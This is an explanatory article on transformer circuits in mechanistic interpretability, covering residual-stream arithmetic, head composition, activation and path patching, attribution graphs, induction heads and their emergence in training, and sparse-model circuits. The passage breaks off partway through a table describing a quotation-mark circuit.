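# Circuits that span several layers and tokens in transformer language models

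## How a transformer passes information between layers and tokens

A transformer is the neural network behind almost all current language models. Given a text, it scores every word or word fragment that might come next, using a long series of small calculations arranged in layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those calculations do. Much of it deals with circuits, which are small sets of a model's parts that together produce one recognisable behaviour, such as repeating a phrase or picking the right name. Circuits usually span several layers and several places in the text, since a single layer can do little on its own.

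*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) rewrites the transformer's arithmetic in a form that gives the same results but is far easier to analyze. The paper applies this form to toy models of at most two layers, and most later work on much larger models still uses it.

### One pass through the model

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent model continues with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers in this field often study, each vector has 768 numbers. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. From then on, the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position.

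Each layer updates the running vector at each position in two steps. First, attention heads (GPT-2 small has 12 per layer) copy information from earlier positions and add it to the current position's vector. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (the "neurons"), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the original vector.

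After the last layer, the next token depends only on the vector at the last position, above "in". The model multiplies that vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

All of these steps add to the running vector, and none of them replaces it. So at any layer the vector at position i is exactly a sum, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes as

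x(i) = emb(tᵢ) + pos(i) + Σ Δ_c(i)

Here emb(tᵢ) is the token's own vector, pos(i) is the position vector, and Δ_c(i) is what component c has added at that position, with c running over every head and MLP so far. The last step is a matrix multiplication, so the logits split into corresponding terms, and a researcher can calculate how much each head and each MLP directly added to the score of "Rome". Layer normalisation complicates this by rescaling the vector before each component uses it. Elhage and colleagues fold nearly all of it into the neighbouring matrices, leaving a single scaling factor per position.

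Researchers say that a component "writes" to the stream by adding to it and "reads" from it by multiplying it by a matrix. A head in GPT-2 small works with only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions at a time, so two heads can write in directions that hardly interfere. What a component writes stays in the stream unless another component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found some heads and neurons that seem to do this by reading a signal and writing its negative, perhaps to free up room. Room is scarce because a typical MLP layer alone has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

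### Inside an attention head

A head does two separable jobs: it sets how much weight each position gets, and it determines what to carry over from there. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lightly simplified, the output of one head at position i is

out(i) = Σ a(i,j) · x(j) W_OV, summed over all j ≤ i

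and the attention weights a(i,j) come from

a(i,j) = softmax over j ≤ i of [ x(i) W_QK x(j)ᵀ / √d ]

where d is the width of the head (64 in GPT-2 small) and softmax makes the weights positive and lets them sum to 1. W_QK and W_OV are fixed matrices that the model acquired in training. The letters come from the usual way of running the calculation. The current position supplies a query, each candidate position supplies a key, and a good match between query and key means a large weight. The value is what the head takes from a position, and the output matrix puts it back into the stream. W_QK is the product of the query and key matrices, W_OV of the value and output matrices. In the Colosseum prompt, a head working at "in" might put most of its weight on "Colosseum" (the QK half) and bring over something about the building's location (the OV half).

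This split has visible effects on a model's output. Suppose a one-layer model has a single head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK half makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep". The OV half then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", regardless of which word attended to "keep". The head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

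### Three ways for heads to combine

In the first layer, an attention head's input contains only the tokens and their positions. In later layers, the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, and a head can use an earlier head's output to compute its queries, keys or values.

In K-composition, the earlier output enters the later head's keys. For example, if an early head has written at every position which token came just before it, a later head can find "the word after Colosseum", which no single head could find from the words alone. Induction heads, which repeat a pattern seen earlier in the text, rely on K-composition. In Q-composition, the earlier output enters the later head's query. If an earlier layer has written at "in" that the sentence is about a building, a later head at "in" can attend to words that name buildings.

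V-composition changes what information the later head moves, but not where it attends. For example, one head may move information from position 2 to position 5, and a later head may then move it from 5 to 9. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it behaves like one extra head whose attention pattern and OV matrix are the products of the original heads' patterns and matrices. Q- and K-composition can't be described this simply, because they change where the later head attends.

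The weights of two heads give an estimate of how strongly they are coupled. For V-composition the score is ‖W_OV¹ W_OV²‖ / (‖W_OV¹‖ ‖W_OV²‖), where the bars denote a matrix's overall size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The other two kinds of composition have matching formulas. Wang computed scores like this for every possible writer-reader pair in seven models, including some 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs had scores far from what random orientation would give, with some pairs strongly coupled and others pointing away from each other more than expected by chance. This is good evidence that training shapes these channels. But weights show only which channels are available, and a given prompt may use few of them.

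The most important kind of composition seems to depend on the model and the task. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, K-composition mattered most, and removing all virtual heads had little effect. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a tiny two-layer model to pick the unrepeated name from a list of three. Its second layer also used the first layer's output mainly through queries and keys.

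### From layers to paths

The sum over components leads to a second way of describing a model, as a collection of routes from input to output. Run the model once and record every attention weight. Then run it again with those weights held fixed. Leave out the MLPs and treat the normalisation factors as constants, and every head is now a plain linear map. A layer with one head turns x into x + xW, where W is the head's OV matrix (the movement between positions is left implicit). Two such layers, followed by the unembedding matrix U, give

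(x + xW₁)(1 + W₂)U = xU + xW₁U + xW₂U + xW₁W₂U

Expanding the product of layers gives a sum of four end-to-end paths. The direct path from the token to the output can capture only which word tends to follow which. Two other paths each go through one head, and the last goes through both, forming a virtual head.

The same expansion works for 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of GPT-2 small. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the 12 heads or skips the layer. That gives 13 options per layer and 13^12 paths in total, or about 2.3 × 10^13. One path skips every layer, 144 use a single head, and 9,504 use two. More than three quarters use eleven or twelve heads.

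Nobody could inspect 23 trillion paths, but a small number of fairly short ones often carry most of the effect in networks of this type. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) builds on this finding from earlier research. The count is incomplete because the expansion into paths stops at MLPs. An MLP is nonlinear, so its response to a sum is not the sum of its responses to each part. The paths also treat attention as fixed, so they show how information travelled but not why the heads attended where they did, which Q- and K-composition help explain.

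### Which way information can flow

A head at position i uses only what lower layers have produced at positions up to i. An MLP can also use the output of the heads in its own layer, since it runs after them. The model therefore has no loops, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a directed acyclic graph in which any component can influence any later one, even many layers away.

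In "the bank of the river", the vector at "bank" can never reflect the word "river", because "river" comes later, so the model has to work out which kind of bank is meant at "river" or a later token. Heads can only use results from lower layers. If layer 9 produces a result, no head in layer 9 or below can use it, at any position. When one step of a calculation depends on another, the earlier step must therefore finish in a lower layer than the one where the later step begins.

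A component can write information at one token, and attention heads many layers later can read it from there. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) draws on this property. Information can return from later layers to earlier ones only through the output. Once the model has produced a token, that token enters the first layer at a new position and passes through all the layers in turn. The vectors at earlier positions do not change.

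### Finding a circuit

Researchers can represent a transformer as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLPs, often with a separate node for every token position, and whose edges are the connections through the residual stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To find one, researchers need a number that measures the behaviour and a way to intervene on parts of the graph.

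Researchers usually measure a model's preference between two answers by the logit difference. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3 means that the model gives "Mary" about twenty times the probability of "John", because the ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises the logits of all names equally, so the result shows only the preference between these two.

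Ablation is the bluntest way to interfere. Researchers remove a component's contribution and measure how far the number falls. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output as a kind of constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts and so removes only what varies between them. Their reference sentences had three unrelated names, so the average did not even include the information that one name occurs twice.

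Activation patching is more selective. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation, such as the output of a single MLP, with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer maps where the model carries that information. The map leaves out the components that handle language, grammar and the kind of fact requested, because both prompts share these. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead would locate where the model represents the language.

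Researchers who patch activations in only one direction can easily miss part of a circuit. Putting activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron one layer up that responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, since restoring the head's output has no effect while "Peace" is still missing. When two components can each produce the answer without the other, noising either one changes nothing, but denoising identifies both.

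Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so it does not show which later component used the change. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate these effects. It replaces a head's output only where it enters a chosen receiver, such as the queries of one later head. Other heads still get the original value, and the model recomputes everything after the receiver as normal. This separates the head's direct effect on the receiver from effects that pass through a third head.

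Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the technique to any set of paths. In a two-layer network that computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, the input x appears four times, once for each path. To test a claim about which paths matter, one can feed the real prompt to the copies of x on those paths and a different prompt to the other copies, then check whether the output is preserved. This works even when f₁ is nonlinear, so it can handle MLPs, which the expansion into a sum cannot.

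All of these methods take a lot of compute in a large model because there are so many edges to patch one by one. A common shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the effects of all the patches at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output, but it is less accurate than patching them individually.

### Judging a circuit

To test a candidate circuit C in a model M, researchers ablate everything outside C and check whether the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues set out three criteria, in which F is the average logit difference.

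Faithfulness requires the circuit alone to perform about as well as the whole model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Most papers report this criterion, often as a percentage of the full model's performance. The score depends on the type of ablation, and Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the type can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

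A faithful circuit may still be incomplete. If a model has two identical mechanisms and either one suffices, a circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. The completeness criterion detects the missing mechanism by requiring the circuit C and the model M to behave similarly when the same parts are removed from both: for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. In this example, removing the known mechanism from both makes the circuit fail, while the model still works because it has the second mechanism. Checking every subset is impractical, since a circuit of 20 parts has about a million, so researchers sample subsets or search for the worst case.

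The minimality criterion checks that a circuit has no unnecessary components. For each component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other components such that removing v makes a large difference once K has been removed. K is needed because a circuit may contain two identical mechanisms, in which case removing one makes little difference unless the other has already been removed.

### Attribution graphs

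Heads and MLPs are coarse units. A single MLP layer does many unrelated jobs, and even one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, draw a finer graph for each prompt. Its nodes are features, which are learned units that mostly stand for something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or an upcoming acronym.

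The features come from a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using far more units, only a few of which are active at once. In their version, each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. When they replaced all the MLPs in a smaller 18-layer model with the best transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts.

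Half is too few to explain any particular prompt, so the researchers correct the substitute for each prompt they study. At each layer and position, they compute the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's, and add it as an "error node". They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The substitute then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold above which each feature becomes active.

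This makes it possible to divide up influence by simple arithmetic. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes between them, both straight along the residual stream and through the OV matrices of the frozen heads. The edges that arrive at a feature sum to its total input before the threshold, a relation that Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, state compactly for transcoders that cover one layer each. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph accounts for them. The graph also has no account of why a head attended where it did, because the frozen patterns leave out the QK half.

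Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph, keeping the nodes that most influence the output, either directly or through other nodes. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and lose around 20% of the behaviour explained. People then group similar features by hand. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the simplified graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's initial, and from there to features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

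The graph describes only the substitute model, which could reach the right answer by different means than the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test the graph on the original model. They flip the sign of a group of features, hold the attention patterns fixed, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the acronym case, suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA" as an opening. Over many pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the upstream feature. This makes the graphs a good source of hypotheses, though any single edge still needs its own test. Yang and colleagues applied the method to a model that takes both images and text, but they intervened on the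 version with transcoders in place of the MLPs, so their experiment cannot rule out that the original model works differently.

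## Repeating a pattern seen earlier in the text

If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again, a language model raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. It can do the same with a name that never appeared in its training data. The induction circuit responsible for this consists of two attention heads in different layers. It also forms part of larger circuits, including the one GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name in a sentence.

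### The two heads

In the sequence "K M T K", each letter is one token. M followed K the first time, so if the pattern repeats, M comes next.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it, and copies the identity of the token there into the current position's vector. The vector at M now contains a trace of K as well as M itself. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token with these traces. At the final K, its query comes from K, and its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote. Suppose a match scores 5 and a mismatch scores 0:

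| Position | Token | Trace of the preceding token | Match with K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | 0 |
| 2 | M | K | 5 |
| 3 | T | M | 0 |
| 4 | K | T | 0 |

The softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 3) = 148.4/151.4, or about 0.98. The other three positions share the remaining 0.02. The OV half of the induction head then copies the token at position 2 into the vector at position 4, which raises the logit of M.

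This is K-composition, because the output of the previous-token head enters the keys of the induction head. The part of the attention score that matters is

score(i,j) = emb(tᵢ) W_QK W_prevᵀ emb(tⱼ₋₁)ᵀ / √d

where W_prev is the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If the product of the two middle matrices gives a high value for two copies of the same token and a low one for different tokens, the head attends to any position whose predecessor equals the current token. The rule mentions no particular token, so it also works on sequences unlike anything in the training data.

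In practice a head needs a wider margin than 5. With 999 mismatches in the context instead of three, a score of 5 would put only 13% of the attention on M, and getting back above 99% would take a score of about 12. If K has occurred several times with different successors, the attention spreads over all of them, and the output roughly reflects how often each has followed K in this text.

### Why one layer is not enough

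In a one-layer model, the attention score between the final K and the M at position 2 can depend only on those two tokens and their positions, so nothing at position 2 shows that K came before it. A head could learn to attend a fixed distance back, but the earlier K might be anywhere.

One-layer models therefore copy in a cruder way. In one such model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied. These heads attend to earlier tokens that often follow the current one in ordinary text, and raise the probability that those tokens come next. Sometimes this resembles induction. For example, the tokenizer has a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space. Some heads attend from "R" back to the complete name and predict "alph". But the model had to learn this particular combination in training, so the method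 doesn't work for arbitrary strings of letters.

Two layers can also repeat the pattern through Q-composition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 has induction heads that work this way. An earlier head at the final K attends to the previous K and copies its position vector, which represents position 1. The induction head shifts this by one and attends to position 2. This works only in models that add position vectors to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does.

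### Evidence from a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues discovered the K-composition version by computing composition scores for every pair of heads in a two-layer attention-only model. Several second-layer heads read the output of one first-layer head through their keys, and that first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token. The team later found a bug in the code that computed the scores. The corrected scores still show this link, but they also show that two of the induction heads use another head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is somewhat more complex than the two-head version.

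To test their explanation, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with random tokens, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier copy.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also tested the weights directly. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor it is multiplied by. For the matrix that maps an attended token to its effect on the logits, positive eigenvalues mean roughly that groups of tokens raise their own scores, which amounts to copying. For the matrix that compares the current token with the trace of a preceding token, they mean that tokens match themselves. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices. This check is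 partly independent of the composition scores, since a strong connection between two heads could have had negative eigenvalues. It doesn't prove copying, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some individual tokens.

Elhage and colleagues measured the contribution of virtual attention heads, which was small, by freezing all attention patterns and running the model repeatedly. In the first run, no head's output reached the residual stream. Each later run inserted the outputs saved from the run before, which allowed chains one head longer, and the fall in loss showed how much the longer chains contributed. Virtual heads may matter more in deep models, which have far more of them. They can also be useful, for example by attending to the subject of the previous clause. The researchers rarely saw a single head that attends exactly two tokens back, perhaps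 because two previous-token heads in a row already do this.

### Sudden appearance in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to. They also measured how much a model benefits from a longer context by comparing its loss at the 50th token with its loss at the 500th. The loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token.

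In models with at least two layers, this benefit rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. A gain of 0.4 nats means the correct token gets about 1.5 times the probability. The benefit then stayed roughly constant and was similar in small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little benefit from context.

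The predictions changed as one would expect from induction. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Later work explains some of the timing. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied simplified attention-only models that must complete a pair of tokens. The answer always stands earlier in the text, but for common tokens the model can also memorise the usual partner. Memorising is easier, so it comes first, and it removes much of the pressure to learn induction. If a fraction r of tokens is rare, and common tokens have an unusual partner with frequency v, the training signal for the induction circuit shrinks to

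r + (1 − r)v

of its original strength. With r and v both at 0.1, that is 19%. Repetition has the opposite effect. When the relevant pair occurs b times in a long context, the signal is about b times as strong.

Which heads form the circuit depends partly on chance. In a three-layer model with one head per layer, an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such models from different starting values and found sharp boundaries between the starting values that led to each circuit. Making a circuit's own parts stronger at the start didn't reliably cause that circuit to form. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 also seemed to form only when part of the circuit in layers 2 and 3 started out strong, perhaps because this held back the circuit in layers 1 and 3.

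An induction circuit can also disappear after it forms. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Models trained on few chains memorised them all, while models trained on many abruptly formed an induction circuit, which also worked on new chains. At intermediate numbers, models formed the induction circuit first and then gradually replaced it with memorisation. These models had MLPs, and the queries, keys and values of the induction step ran mainly through the first one. Induction doesn't require an MLP, so the two-head account describes the minimum circuit, to which a trained model may add other parts.

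### The link to in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of it, even in large models. Part of their evidence is that induction heads form at the same point in training that in-context learning sharply improves. This timing alone can't establish the claim, because models may learn at that point to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one of the results.

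To get stronger evidence, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at one position with the key before it:

k(j) → s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j−1)

Each head learns its own mixing weight s, between 0 and 1, so a key can include information about the preceding token without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models learned to benefit from a longer context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training than without it. This is good evidence that one-layer models had lacked only a way to include the preceding token in the key.

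The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, nearly all the benefit from context came from induction heads. Results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because heads and MLPs can produce the benefit jointly. The researchers had no such results for their largest models.

The evidence for large models consists partly of examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copied random sequences also matched more abstract patterns. One attended from a word in a German sentence to the matching place in the English and French versions. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Induction heads can evidently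 do more than literal copying, but a few examples don't show how much of in-context learning depends on them.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a rival explanation for in-context learning, function-vector heads, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a compact code for the task that the prompt demonstrates, such as "give the antonym". To find such heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, insert the average into a prompt whose example answers are shuffled, and check whether the correct answer becomes more likely.

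Function-vector heads resemble induction heads in some ways. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the most influential ones in GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might, but that only some of them behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt compared the 2% of heads that scored highest as function-vector heads with the 2% that scored highest as induction heads. The two sets did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. The typical function-vector head still had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads.

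This correlation can mislead an ablation study, because removing induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt ran ablations on few-shot tasks, where the prompt gives ten solved examples and then a new question. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads hurt performance about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still greatly reduced performance.

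Much of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from the choice of measure. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads had a larger effect than function-vector heads on the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, though the gap between the two kinds of head narrowed as models grew. Induction heads help a model predict later text from earlier text, as Olsson and colleagues found, but they aren't the main reason large models can learn a task from a few examples.

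Induction may still help models acquire that ability. In the Pythia models, whose developers released copies from many stages of training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning the simpler induction mechanism helps models learn the function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs at once, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is more divided. However, function-vector heads with low induction scores were also important for few-shot tasks, which is evidence against this alternative.

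### Copying words and copying meanings

A head that copies one token at a time can't easily translate, because a word may have a different number of tokens in each language. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or names.

One way to find concept induction heads is to look for heads that raise the probability of a word's second token before the model has produced the first. For example, "waxwing" is split into "w", "ax" and "wing", and such a head raises the probability of "ax" when the next token should still be "w". The heads found this way attend to the end of the word's earlier occurrence, where models tend to gather its meaning. When Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta, is about to repeat "windowpane", its token induction heads attend to "window" and its concept induction heads attend to the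 final "ane".

The researchers then removed each kind of head and asked models to continue lists of words. Without concept heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy. It could still translate after losing its token heads, but failed to copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words after either removal, since one kind of head was enough. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

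Models without their top 32 token heads also began to paraphrase. When Llama-2-7b had to repeat a sentence, it kept most of the meaning but dropped a phrase and changed the word order. Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression.

In translation, concept heads seem to supply the word's meaning and function-vector heads the output language. Feucht and colleagues took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt for translating a Spanish word into Italian and patched them into a prompt for translating a Japanese word into Chinese. The model then gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one kept the German word's meaning but changed the output language to English. The two groups of heads overlap, though. In both Llama models, the top-scoring concept head was also the top-scoring function-vector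 head.

### Argument names in Python code

A more complex circuit uses induction to find what to search for next. Programmers often describe a Python function in a docstring, a block of text under the function's first line. In one common style, each argument gets a line that starts with ":param". If a function has the arguments load, size, files and last, and the docstring has already covered load and size, "files" should come after the third ":param".

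A four-layer attention-only model trained on text and code gets this right about 75% of the time. It could do so partly by counting lines, so a second test added extra arguments to the function to rule this out. The model then had to find the argument listed after "size", which it did 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

The circuit prepares two pieces of information in parallel. In the list of arguments, a second-layer head copies "size" to the comma after it, and a third-layer head copies it from the comma to "files", so the vector at "files" contains information about the argument before it. Together these two heads act as a virtual attention head that reaches back two tokens. An induction circuit in the first two layers finds what followed the previous ":param", which is "size", and copies it to the third ":param".

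In the fourth layer, two heads at the third ":param" combine the results. Their query contains "size", which matches the trace at "files", so they copy "files" to the output. This last step works like induction, except that it matches a token fetched by an earlier induction head instead of the current token. The step therefore uses Q-composition as well as K-composition, and the whole circuit has three levels of composition.

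One second-layer head attends to the last few tokens at a comma and acts as an induction head at ":param". It also attends more to the most recent docstring line, so it retrieves "size" rather than "load". Swapping the position vectors of the two words hardly changed this bias, but swapping the attention patterns of one first-layer head reversed it. That first-layer head attends roughly evenly to all earlier tokens, so its attention to the start of the text falls as the text gets longer, which indicates how far along a token is.

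The researchers estimated that the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance. The circuit looks somewhat better when judged by accuracy. With only its eight heads intact, the model chose correctly 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. Keeping three more heads intact raised the 42% to 58%. Removing two other heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so some heads interfere with this task.

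### Longer chains of lookups

In k-hop induction, the model repeats the lookup k times. In the sequence "C D B C A B A", one hop from the final A gives B, because B followed the previous A. A second hop gives C, which followed the previous B, and a third gives D, which followed the previous C. All the links are in the prompt, unlike when a model chains facts stored in its weights.

The obvious method adds a layer for every hop, but a transformer can do much better because it processes all positions at once. After two layers, every position can already have found where one hop leads. In the third layer, the final A can go to the B it found and read off where that B leads, which completes two hops in one further step. Each extra layer roughly doubles the number of hops. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that the number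 of layers needed is at most

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. One hop takes two layers, as in the ordinary induction circuit. Two or three hops take three layers, and a thousand take only eleven.

They also showed that the depth must grow in proportion to log k if a widely held conjecture about parallel computers is true. The conjecture is that when many machines, each with a small memory, must tell one ring of N points from two rings of half the size, the number of rounds of communication they need grows in proportion to log N. The result also assumes that the vector at each position is small compared with the length of the text, since otherwise one position could collect the whole text and compute the answer alone. Transformers they trained on the task followed the same relation between depth and hops, and the solution these models learned resembled the one in the proof.

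Musat and colleagues analyzed two five-layer models that had learned two-hop induction. They split the weights into 1,428 simple operations, such as "attend to the previous position", and gradually removed the least important ones. Both models kept the four operations that the theory predicts: a previous-token step, two matching steps and a readout. In both, the three attention steps were in three different layers, the minimum depth given by the formula for two hops.

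The models also relied on helper operations that aren't part of the standard mechanism:

| | Full model | Circuit with helpers | Four expected operations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 93.8% | 92.2% (three helpers) | 59.4% |
| Second model | 90.6% | 84.4% (one helper) | 71.9% |

The helpers seem to reduce attention to irrelevant tokens. For example, the helper in the second model lowers the attention score of any position that holds the same token as the current position. The accuracy figures show that the helpers matter a great deal, especially in the first model. Some share a head with one of the expected operations, so a method that keeps or removes whole heads would not reveal them.

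## Closing quotation marks and brackets in a sparsely connected model

In a model the size of GPT-2 small, the two heads of an induction circuit have nearly 400,000 weights between them. Researchers can describe what each head does, but they can't follow the calculation weight by weight. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made it possible to do so for a few simple tasks by training small models in which most weights are exactly zero. They found circuits small enough to draw in full, including one that picks the right closing quotation mark with nine weights.

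### Training and pruning

The models have nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 and learn from Python code. After every training step, the researchers keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with all weights in use and reduce the share they keep over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

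Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few of the residual stream's channels, which are the individual numbers that make it up. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels. The researchers also added a non-sparse table of which token tends to follow which, so that the few remaining weights don't have to store this.

To isolate circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. The nodes are much smaller than attention heads. Each node is a single neuron, one number in a head's query, key or value, or one channel at the point where a component reads or writes it. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes.

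Every node gets an on/off switch, and an optimizer sets the switches to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data. The switches are the same at every token and for every prompt, so the circuit describes the whole task, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt.

### The quotation-mark circuit

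A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. In this task, the opening mark shares a token with a bracket, as in `("` or `('`, and the model must choose between `")` and `')` at the end of the string. The circuit has these edges:

| Token | Layer | Connection | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening mark | 0 (MLP) | Channel 207 to neuron 863, which detects double marks | 1 |
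| Opening mark | 0 (MLP) | Channel 205 to neuron 2790, which detects single marks | 1 |
| Opening mark | 0 (MLP) | Both neurons to channel 985, "this is a quotation mark" | 2 |
| Opening mark | 0 (MLP) | Both neurons to channel 460, "which kind" | 2 |
| Opening mark | 10 (attention) | Channel 985 to the head's key | 1 |
| Opening mark | 10 (attention) | Channel 460 to the head's value | 1 |
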